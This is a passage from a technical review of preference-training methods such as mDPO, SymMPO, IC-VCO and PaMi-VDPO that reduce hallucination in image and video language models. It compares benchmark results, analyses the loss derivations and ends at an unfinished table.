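| Rotation by 10 to 80 degrees | 2.47 | 12.5 |
| Random crop | 2.69 | 11.3 |
| Entirely black | 2.90 | 12.3 |

The selected mask hides less than a third as much of the image as the random blocks but gave better results on both tests. This suggests that what the mask hides matters more than how much. Rotation may have done badly because most descriptions of an image remain true after it is rotated. However, the ratings come from only 96 questions, and the other methods rank differently on the two tests.

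CLIP compares the two images without considering the question or the answer, so the mask with the largest effect might cover the cook's face and leave the container and the table visible. The model would then learn to doubt a true answer about the container. Choosing the mask that most lowers the probability of the important words in the answer would address this, provided the model already uses the right part of the image.

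Coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0% to 46.7%, so this model, too, describes less after training. To check whether shorter descriptions explained the improvement, Feng and colleagues compared their model with DAMA, another preference-training method, on Object HalBench. Their model mentioned an absent object in 4.3% of descriptions, compared with 10.3% for DAMA. The two had similar recall, 52.3% and 54.5%, so brevity cannot explain most of this gap.

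They also compared how LLaVA represents 200 images with and without important visual content. The two groups overlapped heavily both before and after DPO, which supports the view that DPO failed to fix the weakness rather than causing it.

### Using altered images to write the answers

*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses altered images to produce better answer pairs as well as to compare images. In one kind of pair, the chosen answer is the model's response to the original image plus an enlarged crop of the region it attends to most, and the rejected answer is its response when that region is partly erased. In the other kind, the model gives the chosen answer from a clean image and the rejected answer from a noisy one. Training then presents both answers with the noisy image, to teach the model to answer correctly despite the noise.

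Another loss raises the probability of the chosen answer with the enlarged crop relative to its probability with the partly erased image. Like mDPO's image-pair loss, it is unaffected by a change in the answer's probability that is the same for both images. The formula also includes the rejected answer, but only through probabilities from the frozen reference model. That term therefore acts as a fixed threshold and doesn't teach the model anything about the rejected answer.

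Zhang and colleagues took their images and questions from RLHF-V but did not use its human preferences. They compared their method with DPO trained on the original human-corrected pairs:

| Model | Training | HallusionBench accuracy | MMHalBench rating | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 48.2 | 1.97 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 51.3 | 2.08 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | P2-DPO | 55.6 | 2.43 | 26.7 |
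| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 61.0 | 3.47 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DPO | 62.6 | 3.63 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | P2-DPO | 65.2 | 3.94 | 24.9 |

The newer Qwen model had a higher MMHalBench rating before training than Bunny had after mDPO, so Bunny's 2.96 is now mainly of historical interest. P2-DPO still improved the newer model. The gains for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B were slight, and it scored lower on HallusionBench with P2-DPO than with DPO (58.6% against 59.1%).

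The answer pairs and the loss both changed, so the table does not isolate the effect of comparing images. In LLaVA's ablation, removing only the image-comparison loss lowered HallusionBench accuracy from 55.6% to 53.4% and raised the AMBER rate from 29.3% to 33.1%. The main comparison gives the full method's AMBER rate as 26.7%, not 29.3%. Without the image-comparison loss, the model still did slightly better than with DPO on human-corrected pairs. On these figures, the new answer pairs and the image comparison each account for about half of the HallusionBench advantage over DPO. There is no mDPO run on these data.

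TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs and marks where the answer is, tests grounding more directly. The average attention inside the marked area was 14.7 times that outside it in the original LLaVA, 15.6 times after DPO and 18.7 times after P2-DPO. On examples where attention was well focused, accuracy was 66.3%, 65.7% and 70.1%, respectively. DPO therefore directed slightly more attention to the right area without making the model better at reading it. However, the well-focused examples can differ between models, which makes the accuracies harder to compare.

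The other test added noise to the images in POPE. At a moderate noise level, P2-DPO scored more than four F1 points higher than the original LLaVA. Since P2-DPO trains on noisy images, this shows that the model learned to handle a kind of damage it had seen in training. It may not become as robust to other kinds.

### Gains from answer pairs alone, and words that need the image

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Groc-PO*, improved LLaVA-1.5-7B without changing the images. The tasks in their training examples progress from listing objects, to describing the scene or answering a question about it, to reasoning. Correct earlier answers remain in the prompt. LLaVA's MMHalBench rating rose from 2.01 to 2.76, but only to 2.17 when it was trained with DPO on the same pairs without the earlier answers. They attribute the difference to this context.

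Another of their results suggests a different explanation: adding the context while keeping the standard DPO loss raised the rating by only 0.07, to 2.24. Most of the gain came when they also gave more weight to later stages and difficult pairs. A correct list of objects in the prompt also doesn't force the model to use the image, since it may be able to take the same facts from the text. Ye and colleagues' experiments with captions showed that this can greatly reduce what a model learns from images.

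V-DPO, a 2024 method, instead weights training by how much each word's prediction depends on the image. *P2-DPO* lists results for LLaVA trained on RLHF-V, where the AMBER hallucination rate was 27.3% with V-DPO and 34.5% with DPO, but HallusionBench accuracy was almost the same, at 51.6% and 51.3%. *Groc-PO* lists 27.3% for its own DPO baseline, so the AMBER difference may depend on how well the baseline was trained.

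In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) object that such weights favour details the model already recognises. If the model cannot make out the ships in the background, the word "ships" hardly depends on the image and so receives little weight, even though this is what the model needs to learn.

An alternative is to take the word the model predicts from a blurred image and compare its score with the correct word's, using the clear image for both. Suppose the correct word is "wooden" but the model predicts "marble" from the blurred image. If it still scores "marble" above "wooden" with the clear image, its expectations have overridden the visual evidence, and training puts more weight on "wooden". But if the model predicts "wooden" from the blurred image because kitchen tables are usually wooden,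 the two words are the same and the difference in scores is zero, whether or not the model can detect the wood in the clear image. The measure therefore detects wrong guesses better than correct guesses that aren't based on the image.

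## Whether image-contrast losses are valid, and what symmetric pairs change

The derivation of DPO does not justify the image-pair loss in mDPO. Liu and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 and proposed SymMPO (symmetric multimodal preference optimisation), which goes back to comparing answers, but for two similar images at once. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, make the same objection and put both images into a single prompt.

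### The missing offset

The β log Z terms cancel in DPO only because both answers belong to the same image. In a visual preference pair the images differ, so the reward difference is

r(m_w,q,y) − r(m_l,q,y) = u + c,

where u is the difference between the two implicit rewards and

c = β log Z(m_w,q) − β log Z(m_l,q).

The mDPO loss is −log σ(u). If the Bradley-Terry model applies to images as it does to answers, the loss should be −log σ(u + c). The offset c varies from pair to pair, and computing it would require summing over every possible answer.

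The offset can be large. Suppose "on a wooden surface" and "on a marble worktop" are the only possible answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 20% and 80% with either image. The original image shows wood, so the true answer has a reward of 1 and the false one 0. The damaged image shows neither material, so both answers have a reward of 0. With β at 0.1, Z is 0.2 × e¹⁰ + 0.8, or about 4,406, for the original image and 1 for the damaged one. The offset is 0.1 × ln 4,406 = 0.84, which is most of the difference of 1 between the true answer's rewards with the two images.

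The ideal model for these rewards almost always answers "on a wooden surface" with the original image and keeps its old probabilities with the damaged one. That gives u = 0.1 × ln 5 = 0.16. But if judges preferred the original image in 73% of comparisons, as a reward difference of 1 implies, the mDPO loss would be lowest at u = 1. The answer's probability with the original image cannot exceed 100%, so the model could reach u = 1 only by making the answer about 4,400 times less likely with the damaged image than it was before. The rewards don't justify this, because "wood" is no worse a guess than "marble" when the material isn't visible.

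In practice the label always favours the original image, so both versions of the loss push u upwards. Liu and colleagues show that the offset changes only how strong the push is. The gradient weight is σ(−u − c) with the offset and σ(−u) without it. At the start of training, the offset in the example would lower the weight from 0.50 to 0.30. Liu and colleagues expect a model trained without the offset to focus too much on uninformative images and too little on complex ones. Deng and colleagues describe the offset as an arbitrary shift in the decision boundary for each example. However, both weights are positive, so leaving out a fixed offset never reverses the direction of a pair's push.

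### Why the loss can still work

Liu and colleagues treat c as constant during training, whereas Deng and colleagues say that it depends on the model. If the reward is a fixed property of the judges, c is fixed too. If it is the reward implied by the model in training, substituting it into the definition of Z gives only Z = Z, which is true for any value of Z. Comparisons between answers to the same image do not determine Z either. A designer could therefore set Z to 1 for every image, which makes the offset zero. Ordinary DPO does not need this extra assumption about how scores compare across images.

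It is also possible to justify the loss without any judge, as a contrastive objective, which trains a model to tell matching items from mismatched ones. Take an answer and two equally likely images, and ask which image the answer describes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is the original is

π(y|m_w,q) / ( π(y|m_w,q) + π(y|m_l,q) ) = σ( log π(y|m_w,q) − log π(y|m_l,q) ).

No partition function appears because a language model's probabilities already sum to one. Unlike this classifier, the mDPO loss measures changes from the reference model and scales them by β. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) similarly interprets ordinary DPO as a contrastive ranking of two candidate answers to one prompt. An image pair instead provides two candidate images for one answer.

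Feng and colleagues define a related quantity, the log of the ratio of an answer's probability with the image to its probability without any image. Subtracting the damaged image's value from the original's cancels the probability without an image and leaves how much more the original image supports the answer than the damaged one does. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) justifies such pairs more simply, on the grounds that damaging an image should make the correct answer less likely. This supports the direction of the training but not its strength, which was the problem in the container example.

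Image comparisons can also work well in practice. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) compares Image-DPO with Text-DPO. Image-DPO keeps the answer and corrupts the image by editing, blurring or pixelating it, while Text-DPO keeps the image and varies the answer. Both use the same process for generating questions, images and answers, and Image-DPO scored higher on every metric.

Cancelling Z can make a loss train a model badly even when the loss follows the derivation exactly. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that because Z drops out of DPO, the loss does not train the model to keep a good estimate of it, and offers this as an explanation for likelihood displacement.

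### How symmetric pairs work

SymMPO takes two similar images, m and m′, with correct answers y and y′, and treats each answer as the rejected one for the other image. Writing r for the implicit reward and leaving out the question, the loss is

L_pair = −log σ( r(m,y) − r(m,y′) ) − log σ( r(m′,y′) − r(m′,y) ).

Each difference involves only one image, so the partition function cancels in both.

Suppose m shows the container on wood and m′ shows it on marble. Let T be the model's text-only preference for "wood", and let V be the amount by which each image shifts the model towards the answer that matches it. The two differences are then V + T and V − T.

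| Text-only difference T | Visual difference V | Loss with the wood image | Loss with the marble image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 2.254 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.693 | 0.711 |

In an ordinary preference pair, a text-only difference of 2 would lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.127. In the symmetric pair, it raises the total loss from 1.386 to 2.254, because the loss rises more on the marble image than it falls on the wood image. The total can fall below 1.386 only if the model's preference changes with the image.

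Symmetric pairs also keep a text-only preference from weakening the training signal. When V is zero, the two halves of the loss give V gradient weights of σ(−T) and σ(T), which add up to 1. At T = 3 the weights are 0.047 and 0.953, and an ordinary pair would provide only the first.

L_pair is only one term in SymMPO's loss. Another is ordinary DPO on the original image, with a separately written rejected answer, and this term can still reward a text-only preference. SymMPO also applies mDPO's anchor to the correct answer for each image. The last term penalises the squared difference between the model's preference margins for the two images. Liu and colleagues add this penalty because similar images should produce similar margins, but it also directly penalises text-only preferences, since the margins are V + T and V − T and so differ by 2T. The penalty has a weight of only 0.0001, but it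 uses log-probability ratios that have not been multiplied by β, so with T = 2 and β = 0.1 it adds 0.0001 × 40² = 0.16 to the loss.

How much visual detail the model has to use depends on the images. Liu and colleagues pair each image with the one in the dataset with the most similar CLIP vector. In one of their examples, a green forest with layered rocks is paired with an autumn forest with a fallen log. Each answer describes its scene at length, but the colour of the leaves would be enough to match the answers to the images. In another example, the question is how the people at a dining table know each other. The answer for the second image is that they are likely related or close friends, gathered for a meal. Much of this is also true of the first image, but training treats the whole answer as rejected for that image.

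### SymMPO compared with DPO and mDPO

Liu and colleagues trained all three methods on the same 21,400 images and questions, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger multimodal model, wrote a caption for each image, and the reference model answered each question several times. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then compared the answers with the caption and wrote a preferred answer from the claims that agreed with it and a rejected answer from those that did not. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

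| Training | Object HalBench hallucination rate | MMHalBench rating | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56.5 | 2.26 | 71.8 | 74.5 | 41.7 |
| DPO | 12.9 | 2.44 | 71.3 | 82.6 | 40.2 |
| mDPO | 19.9 | 2.71 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 42.8 |
| SymMPO | 19.5 | 2.89 | 82.6 | 87.7 | 44.3 |

SymMPO and mDPO both did better than DPO on every test except Object HalBench, where DPO was clearly best. SymMPO's lead over mDPO is much less certain. On MMHalBench it was 0.18, which could easily be chance because the benchmark has only 96 questions, and it was 0.08 with the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA.

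The AMBER accuracies probably exaggerate DPO's weakness. DPO lowered the 7B model's accuracy by half a point but raised its F1 by eight points. For the 13B model, DPO's accuracy was 69.2% and its F1 was 84.6. With errors on 30.8% of questions, an F1 of 84.6 would require correct "no" answers on another 84.6% of questions. The total would exceed 100%, so the two figures cannot come from the same set of yes/no answers. The scoring program may have counted replies it could not read as "yes" or "no" as errors in the accuracy but left them out of the F1. If so, DPO's low accuracy partly reflects the form of its replies. For the 7B model, SymMPO leads DPO by 5 points on F1, compared with 11 on accuracy.

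Liu and colleagues were surprised by DPO's lead on Object HalBench and blame the captions, which concentrate on objects and the general scene and neglect fine details. As a result, the preference pairs contain errors about those details. They argue that these errors do more harm in long descriptions than in yes/no questions. But DPO learned from the same caption-based pairs and did best. SymMPO also learned from caption-based answers for the second image, but mDPO had almost the same hallucination rate as SymMPO without them. Besides, Object HalBench counts objects, which the captions covered well by Liu and colleagues' own account.

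The seven-point gap between DPO and mDPO is more than twice its standard error, and the 13B models showed a similar gap (15.4% for DPO, 20.9% for mDPO and 20.4% for SymMPO). A simpler explanation may be that DPO made the model mention fewer objects. Counting the real objects in each model's descriptions would test this.

Removing parts of SymMPO's loss helps show where its gains came from:

| Part removed | Object HalBench hallucination rate | MMHalBench rating | AMBER accuracy |
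|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.5 | 2.89 | 82.6 |
| symmetric pair loss | 18.1 | 2.53 | 81.7 |
| margin penalty | 21.1 | 2.40 | 82.0 |
| anchor | 21.6 | 2.39 | 79.5 |

Without the symmetric pair loss, SymMPO's AMBER accuracy was still 10.4 points higher than DPO's, so most of that gain did not require the corrected loss. The loss seems to matter more on MMHalBench, where removing it lowered the rating by 0.36. But that rating is very sensitive to the settings. It was 2.61, 3.07 and 2.89 with pair-loss weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and these differences are larger than SymMPO's lead over mDPO. Liu and colleagues also chose SymMPO's learning rate and the weights of the pair loss and margin penalty using results on the same benchmarks, which gives SymMPO an advantage over the two baselines.

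They then replaced the similar images with black images, crops at half the width and height, noisy copies, and synthetic images generated from captions. SymMPO did better than mDPO with every replacement except the black images. They explain that a black image has no meaningful correct answer, so the model learns nothing useful from SymMPO's second comparison. mDPO doesn't need an answer for the black image, because the model only has to learn that the original image's answer fits the black image less well.

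mDPO beat SymMPO only when the second image was black. If the missing offset were mDPO's main weakness, this should have been a hard case for it, because a photograph and a black image support very different answers and probably have very different partition functions. The test is not conclusive, because the black images also gave SymMPO unusable answers. SymMPO did better with the other images, but it also learned from the correct answer for the second image, which mDPO never used. Its advantage there could come from these extra answers or from the corrected loss.

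### Putting both images in one prompt

Deng and colleagues' method, in-context visual contrastive optimisation (IC-VCO), puts both images in the prompt in random order, with an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The model learns to prefer the correct answer for that image to the answer for the other one. Since both answers follow the same prompt, the partition function cancels.

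Users normally provide one image, so training also includes single-image comparisons of the same answers. When the two-image comparison favours the correct answer, and more strongly than the single-image comparison does, an extra loss pulls the single-image preference towards the two-image one.

Deng and colleagues used two sets of training pairs. The first was a version of the SymMPO data with synthetic second images. The second had 19,453 pairs, for which an image-editing model changed one detail of each original image and a multimodal model made the matching change in the answer, altering as few words as possible. The average CLIP similarity between the two images was 94.7 for edited pairs and 72.9 for synthetic ones, so edited pairs have fewer easy differences in style or background.

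Every method received the correct answers for both images, which removes SymMPO's advantage in data. The comparison also includes S-VCO, the method from *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025), which compares images in both directions and adds text-only samples. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, including HallusionBench and AMBER, for two models with seven billion parameters:

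| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic pairs | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited pairs | LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic pairs | LLaVA-OneVision, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

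mDPO and SymMPO are within 0.2 points of each other in all four columns, and each is ahead in two. This is the best evidence that the missing offset matters little in practice, though the SymMPO runs left out its ordinary DPO term, which would have needed extra rejected answers.

In this experiment, plain DPO seems to have used each image's answer as the rejected answer for the other image. If so, it already included the symmetric comparison, and SymMPO's lead over it must come from the anchor or the margin penalty. The anchor is more likely, because removing it from IC-VCO lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's score on edited pairs from 63.35 to 61.15, below mDPO's 62.02.

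For LLaVA-OneVision, improving the pairs helped as much as improving the loss. DPO trained on edited pairs scored 66.08, slightly higher than mDPO, S-VCO and SymMPO trained on synthetic pairs. For LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, the edited pairs barely helped DPO. The edited-pair runs also focused the single-image comparison on the words that describe the edit, so they differed in more than their images. All the trained models had first been fine-tuned on correct answers, which accounts for an unknown part of their gains over the untrained models.

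Deng and colleagues tested the mismatch more directly by comparing DPO with a version that contrasts images instead of answers. The image version scored 1.97 points lower on synthetic pairs and 0.56 points lower on edited pairs. The smaller drop on edited pairs fits the objection, since nearly identical images should have similar partition functions.

There is another possible explanation. If training uses both directions of a symmetric pair, comparing images involves the same four implicit rewards as L_pair, grouped by answer:

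−log σ( r(m,y) − r(m′,y) ) − log σ( r(m′,y′) − r(m,y′) ).

The omitted offsets are c in the first half of the loss and −c in the second. As in mDPO, a preference that depends only on the text leaves this loss at its starting value, here 1.386, whereas L_pair would penalise it. Comparing images may therefore work less well, whatever the effect of the offset, because it does not correct existing text-only preferences.

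IC-VCO had the best average in every column, leading the next-best method by about 1.2 points for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and by 0.3 to 0.5 for LLaVA-OneVision. The cancelled partition function is unlikely to be the main reason, because SymMPO also cancels it. Comparing the images side by side is a more likely reason. On edited pairs, training LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with only the two-image comparison gave 62.69, more than SymMPO's 62.11. When Deng and colleagues regrouped the two-image comparisons so that the prompts no longer matched, performance also fell, but by less than in the single-image test.

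The gains did not extend to every skill. On AMBER's questions about relations between objects, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave scored 74.5 before training, 76.2 after DPO on edited pairs and 70.5 after IC-VCO on the same pairs. Deng and colleagues suggest the data may be partly responsible, since only 828 of the edits changed a relation.

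## Video trials that compare the original clip with altered clips

PaMi-VDPO applies the idea behind mDPO's image pairs to video. The model learns to prefer an original clip to altered versions of it, while the question and answer stay the same. Ding and colleagues object to ordinary DPO because preference data are expensive to produce and go out of date as the model changes. They also argue that, because training compares only the responses, the model "may prioritize linguistic style over addressing misalignment with visual content".

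### What supports the claim about style

Ding and colleagues cite *MDPO* for the claim about style, but in that paper Wang and colleagues tested Bunny and LLaVA-1.5 only on still images. Wang and colleagues also describe "language-only preferences", a category broader than style that covers anything a model can prefer without the picture. A model that favours "on a wooden table" because kitchen tables are usually wooden has a language-only preference about content, which would survive if someone rewrote both answers in the same style. Wang and colleagues' no-image experiment cannot separate style from content, because deleting the image leaves both kinds of cue in the text.

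The direct evidence from Ding and colleagues consists of two example answers, one about a lunch box and one about fighting dogs. Such examples can show that a DPO-trained model still misdescribes some clips, but not how often. They are also easy to find, since the final PaMi-VDPO model scored 2.6 points higher than the DPO model on VideoHallucer's 976 question pairs and so must have got at least 25 or so pairs right that the DPO model got wrong.

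Two wrong answers are also not enough to identify their cause. The model may have made the same mistakes before preference training, or the sampled frames may have missed the decisive moment. To test whether style caused a mistake, an experimenter could rewrite the true and false answers in each other's style. If the model's preference switched with the style, that would be good evidence that style was the cause. A DPO run without the video would also help, but Ding and colleagues do not report one.

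### VDPO and the choice of altered clip

The simpler version of the method is video direct preference optimisation (VDPO). It takes a clip v, a question q and an answer y from ordinary fine-tuning data and makes an altered clip v′. With r for the implicit reward, the loss is

L = −log σ( r(v,q,y) − r(v′,q,y) ).

VDPO uses the image-pair loss from mDPO, with clips in place of images. mDPO combines that loss with ordinary DPO and a reward anchor, but VDPO uses it alone. VDPO therefore trains without rejected answers, and nothing in its formula discourages the model from making the true answer less likely.

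Ding and colleagues call VDPO an online method because it produces the altered clips during training and needs no preference labels from people or GPT-4. The answers are fixed and come from existing data, so the model never learns from its own hallucinations, whereas in DPO it can, if it wrote the rejected answers.

They trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model for images and video, on 10,000 examples from two collections, TemporalBench and LLaVA-Video-178K. They tried these ways of producing the rejected clip:

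- a random crop described as "less than 20%" of the frame
- a clip from a different video
- another clip from the same long video
- the original frames in shuffled order
- the original frames in reverse order
- frames sampled at a different rate
- a combination of two of these

VideoHallucer measured hallucination, and the average of TempCompass, NExT-QA and Video-MME measured general video understanding. Using another clip from the same video improved the hallucination score by 3.5 points but lowered the general score by 1.1. Reversed clips improved the hallucination score by only 1.0. Alterations that made the scene hard to recognise helped very little. The loss fell quickly with these clips, which suggests that the model could easily reject them. Random images had a similar weakness in mDPO.

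Another clip from the same video probably shows the same people and room, so the model has to use something more specific than the setting to tell the clips apart, but that may not be the detail that matters. *No Place to Hide* points out that real videos contain many changes besides the one of interest, which makes good video pairs expensive to annotate. If the cook has moved to the sink and the camera has turned, the model can distinguish the clips without checking what the container stands on.

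A different problem with shuffled clips is that a model could learn to make any answer less likely whenever the frames are out of order. It could respond to the damage in mDPO's images the same way. An unaltered clip from the same video gives no such cue, which may be one reason it worked better.

Researchers also disagree about how difficult these alterations are. Ding and colleagues count reversed clips among those most similar to the original. *SEASON* (2025), which contrasts clips while the model writes its answer, without preference training, treats both shuffled and reversed clips as easy. In its tests, a negative clip designed to be temporally harder gave better average results than either.

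### When the rejected clip still fits the answer

Whether an altered clip is a good negative depends on the question, so no single alteration is right for a whole dataset. Suppose training uses the reversed clip as the rejected one. If the answer states where an object is, it is true of both clips, because the object is in the same place in each. Ding and colleagues call this false rejection. If the question asks which event came first, the reversed clip does contradict the answer.

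False rejections can take up a growing share of the gradient weight during training. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Suppose that 30% of the pairs are false rejections, and that the model soon reaches a reward difference of 3 on the true rejections but cannot separate the clips in the false ones. Each true rejection then has a weight of 0.047, while each false one still has 0.5, so the false rejections' share of the total weight rises from 30% to about 82%. Their actual effect may be smaller, because the contributions of the two clips partly cancel if the model processes them almost identically. But any difference the model does learn from those pairs, such as the direction of movement, is irrelevant to the answer.

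Ding and colleagues tested the idea with shuffled clips. They used GPT-4o to pick out 3,000 training examples with questions about time, such as the direction, speed or order of events, and called these the "clean" set. They chose another 3,000 examples at random from the same data as the "mixed" set, then trained one VDPO model on each. Training on the clean set reduced hallucination and preserved general performance, whereas training on the mixed set lowered general performance and made the training loss less stable.

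This agrees with the explanation, since shuffling is much more likely to make an answer about time false. But the two sets also teach different things, and practice on questions about time could itself help with the temporal questions in VideoHallucer and with TempCompass, which tests temporal understanding. Ding and colleagues could separate the two effects by training on each set with crops that hide the relevant object instead of shuffling. The clean set's advantage should shrink or disappear if false rejection caused it, and persist if the questions themselves did.

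### How PaMi-VDPO weights several clips

GPT-4o could sort the questions for the whole dataset, but that would bring back the cost of outside labelling. PaMi-VDPO (prompt-aware multi-instance VDPO, where the prompt is the question) instead makes several altered clips for each example and lets the model's own predictions determine how much each one counts. All the alterations keep the clip fairly similar to the original. The hope is that at least one of them makes the answer false. For altered clips v₁ to v_N, the loss is

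L = −log σ( r(v,q,y) − Σᵢ αᵢ r(vᵢ,q,y) ).

Each weight αᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for a clip that changes the model's predictions more. Ding and colleagues measure the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If P is the model's prediction with the original clip, Q its prediction with the altered clip, and M the average of the two,

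JS(P,Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

The sums run over the possible next words. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and rises to log 2, or about 0.693, when they have nothing in common.

In the container example, suppose the model chooses only between "wooden" and "marble" and gives "wooden" an 80% probability with the original clip. The last column turns divergences into weights with a simple rule, dividing each by their total.

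| Altered clip | Probability of "wooden" | JS divergence | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Crop that removes most of the surface | 50% | 0.051 | 0.21 |
| Another clip, with a marble worktop | 20% | 0.193 | 0.79 |

The reversed clip correctly gets no weight, because "on a wooden surface" is still true of it. If the altered clips were weighted equally, a third of the training signal on the rejected side would make a true answer less likely.

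Because these weights add up to one, an equal increase in the answer's likelihood across all clips cancels out, as in VDPO. If they added up to less than one, the model could lower the loss by making the answer more likely whatever the clip showed.

The weights can only reflect differences that already affect the model's predictions. Suppose the question is whether the cook puts the container down before or after washing her hands. The reversed clip is now the best negative. But if the model ignores frame order, it makes the same prediction for both clips, and the reversed clip again gets a weight of zero. The model then learns nothing about order from this example, although order is what it needs to learn.

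This is a realistic worry. *Harnessing Synthetic Preference Data for Enhancing Temporal Understanding of Video-LLMs* (2025) reports that shuffling the frames lowered accuracy by only about 4% on average on its own benchmark, and by about 0.5% for LLaVA-Hound. Zhang, Mao and colleagues observed the same weakness, for still images, in methods that weight words by their dependence on the image.

A set of candidates may also contain no true rejection. If the three divergences were 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0007, the rule in the table would still give the last clip a weight of 0.7, even though the model's predictions had hardly changed. Setting a minimum divergence and skipping examples that fall below it would avoid this.

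### Results on VideoHallucer

These are the overall scores for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, where the model has to answer both questions in a pair correctly:

| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| none | 48.5 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 50.1 |
| DPO | 51.2 |
| VDPO | 51.1 |
| PaMi-VDPO | 53.8 |

PaMi-VDPO gained 5.3 points, compared with 1.6 from fine-tuning alone. Plain VDPO did no better than DPO, which casts some doubt on the claim about style. VDPO pairs the same answer with both clips, so the answer's style can't reveal which clip to prefer. If style had been DPO's main problem, VDPO should have scored higher. False rejections may have cancelled the benefit. PaMi-VDPO's higher score is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it.

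The 2.6-point lead over DPO is also uncertain. If the two models' results differ on a fifth of the 976 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the lead is slightly less than two standard errors. The 5.3-point gain over the original model is much harder to attribute to chance.

The gains differ between two parts of the paper. In a chart near the beginning, DPO, which compares answers, gains 2.2 points, while VDPO with random alterations, which compares clips, is clearly ahead with 3.5. In the main results table, the two methods are about level, with gains of 2.7 for DPO and 2.6 for VDPO. Different alterations or settings could explain the discrepancy.

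The DPO baseline may also be weak. Its answers came from altered clips, and GPT-4o scored them as text, without the video. The caption-based labels for LLaVA-Hound have the same weakness. DPO might have done better with labels from people who had watched the clips.

Ding and colleagues emphasise that PaMi-VDPO outperformed GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues list the 2024 version of GPT-4o at 53.3 on the VideoHallucer leaderboard, half a point below PaMi-VDPO, a difference of about five question pairs.

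### Fewer "yes" answers

Training on altered clips lowered accuracy on the basic questions from 84.1% to 75.5% and raised accuracy on the hallucinated questions from 60.8% to 67.9%. In the examples that Wang and colleagues published for VideoHallucer, the correct answer is "yes" to the basic question and "no" to the hallucinated one. If that holds for all the questions, the share of "yes" answers fell from about 62% to 54%, and the correct share would be 50%.

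*EmotionHallucer* (2025), a similar test for hallucinations about emotions, measures this bias in two ways. Here, the surplus of "yes" answers as a share of all questions fell from 12 to 4 percentage points, and the share of "yes" among the wrong answers fell from 71% to 57%. The training therefore reduced the model's tendency to answer "yes" too often. But average accuracy on single questions went from 72.5% to 71.7%, so there is no sign that the model became better at telling true statements from false ones.

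A general shift towards "no" can still raise the paired score. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% for a basic question and 60% for its hallucinated partner. It answers "yes" to both and fails the pair. If training lowers both probabilities by 20 points, it answers "yes" to the basic question and "no" to the hallucinated one, so it passes, although the gap between the two probabilities is unchanged. The same shift makes other pairs worse. If the probabilities had started at 65% and 75%, the model would now answer "no" to the basic question and "yes" to the hallucinated one, getting both wrong instead of one.

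A shift of this kind should therefore produce more pairs with both answers right and more with both wrong, and the scores fit that pattern. If all three scores average over the same pairs, the share with both answers wrong equals 100 plus the overall score, minus the two separate accuracies. That share rose from 3.6% before training to 10.4% afterwards.

The totals are consistent with a real improvement on some questions, such as those about event order, and losses on others. *MoHallBench* (2026), a test of hallucinations about motion, pairs questions about the same event so that the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. A model that has only become more inclined to say "no" would score higher on the second kind and lower on the first. Open questions would also help, because a bias towards "yes" or "no" has little effect on a free description.

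### A repetition on newer models

In *CounterVid*, Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) used PaMi-VDPO to train three other models and compared it with DPO on answer pairs and with their own method, MixDPO. They argue that random alterations rarely change the action while keeping the scene the same, so they generated clips that do.

Poppi and colleagues start with one frame from a real video. Claude, a multimodal language model, proposes several actions that could follow, such as tipping a bowl and spilling the popcorn. An image editor then makes up to five attempts to draw the last frame of each action, and a video generator fills in the three seconds between the first frame and the last. The clips begin with the same picture but show different actions. For questions about order, they join several clips and put them in a different order for the rejected video. The 26,000 training pairs took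 about 3,000 hours of GPU time, whereas cropping or shuffling a clip takes almost none.

Every clip is synthetic, and a clip rejected in one pair can be chosen in another, which removes an obvious sign of alteration. As in SymMPO, each action description is the chosen answer for its own clip and can be the rejected answer for another clip from the same scene.

MixDPO adds a clip comparison like VDPO's to ordinary DPO. In the table, "DPO" means training on the answer pairs alone. The CounterVid column gives average accuracy on 2,910 held-out questions about synthetic clips, and the VidHalluc column covers only the order of events. Like CounterVid, the VideoHallu test uses synthetic videos.

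| Model | Training | CounterVid | EventHallusion | VidHalluc | VideoHallu | VideoHallucer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
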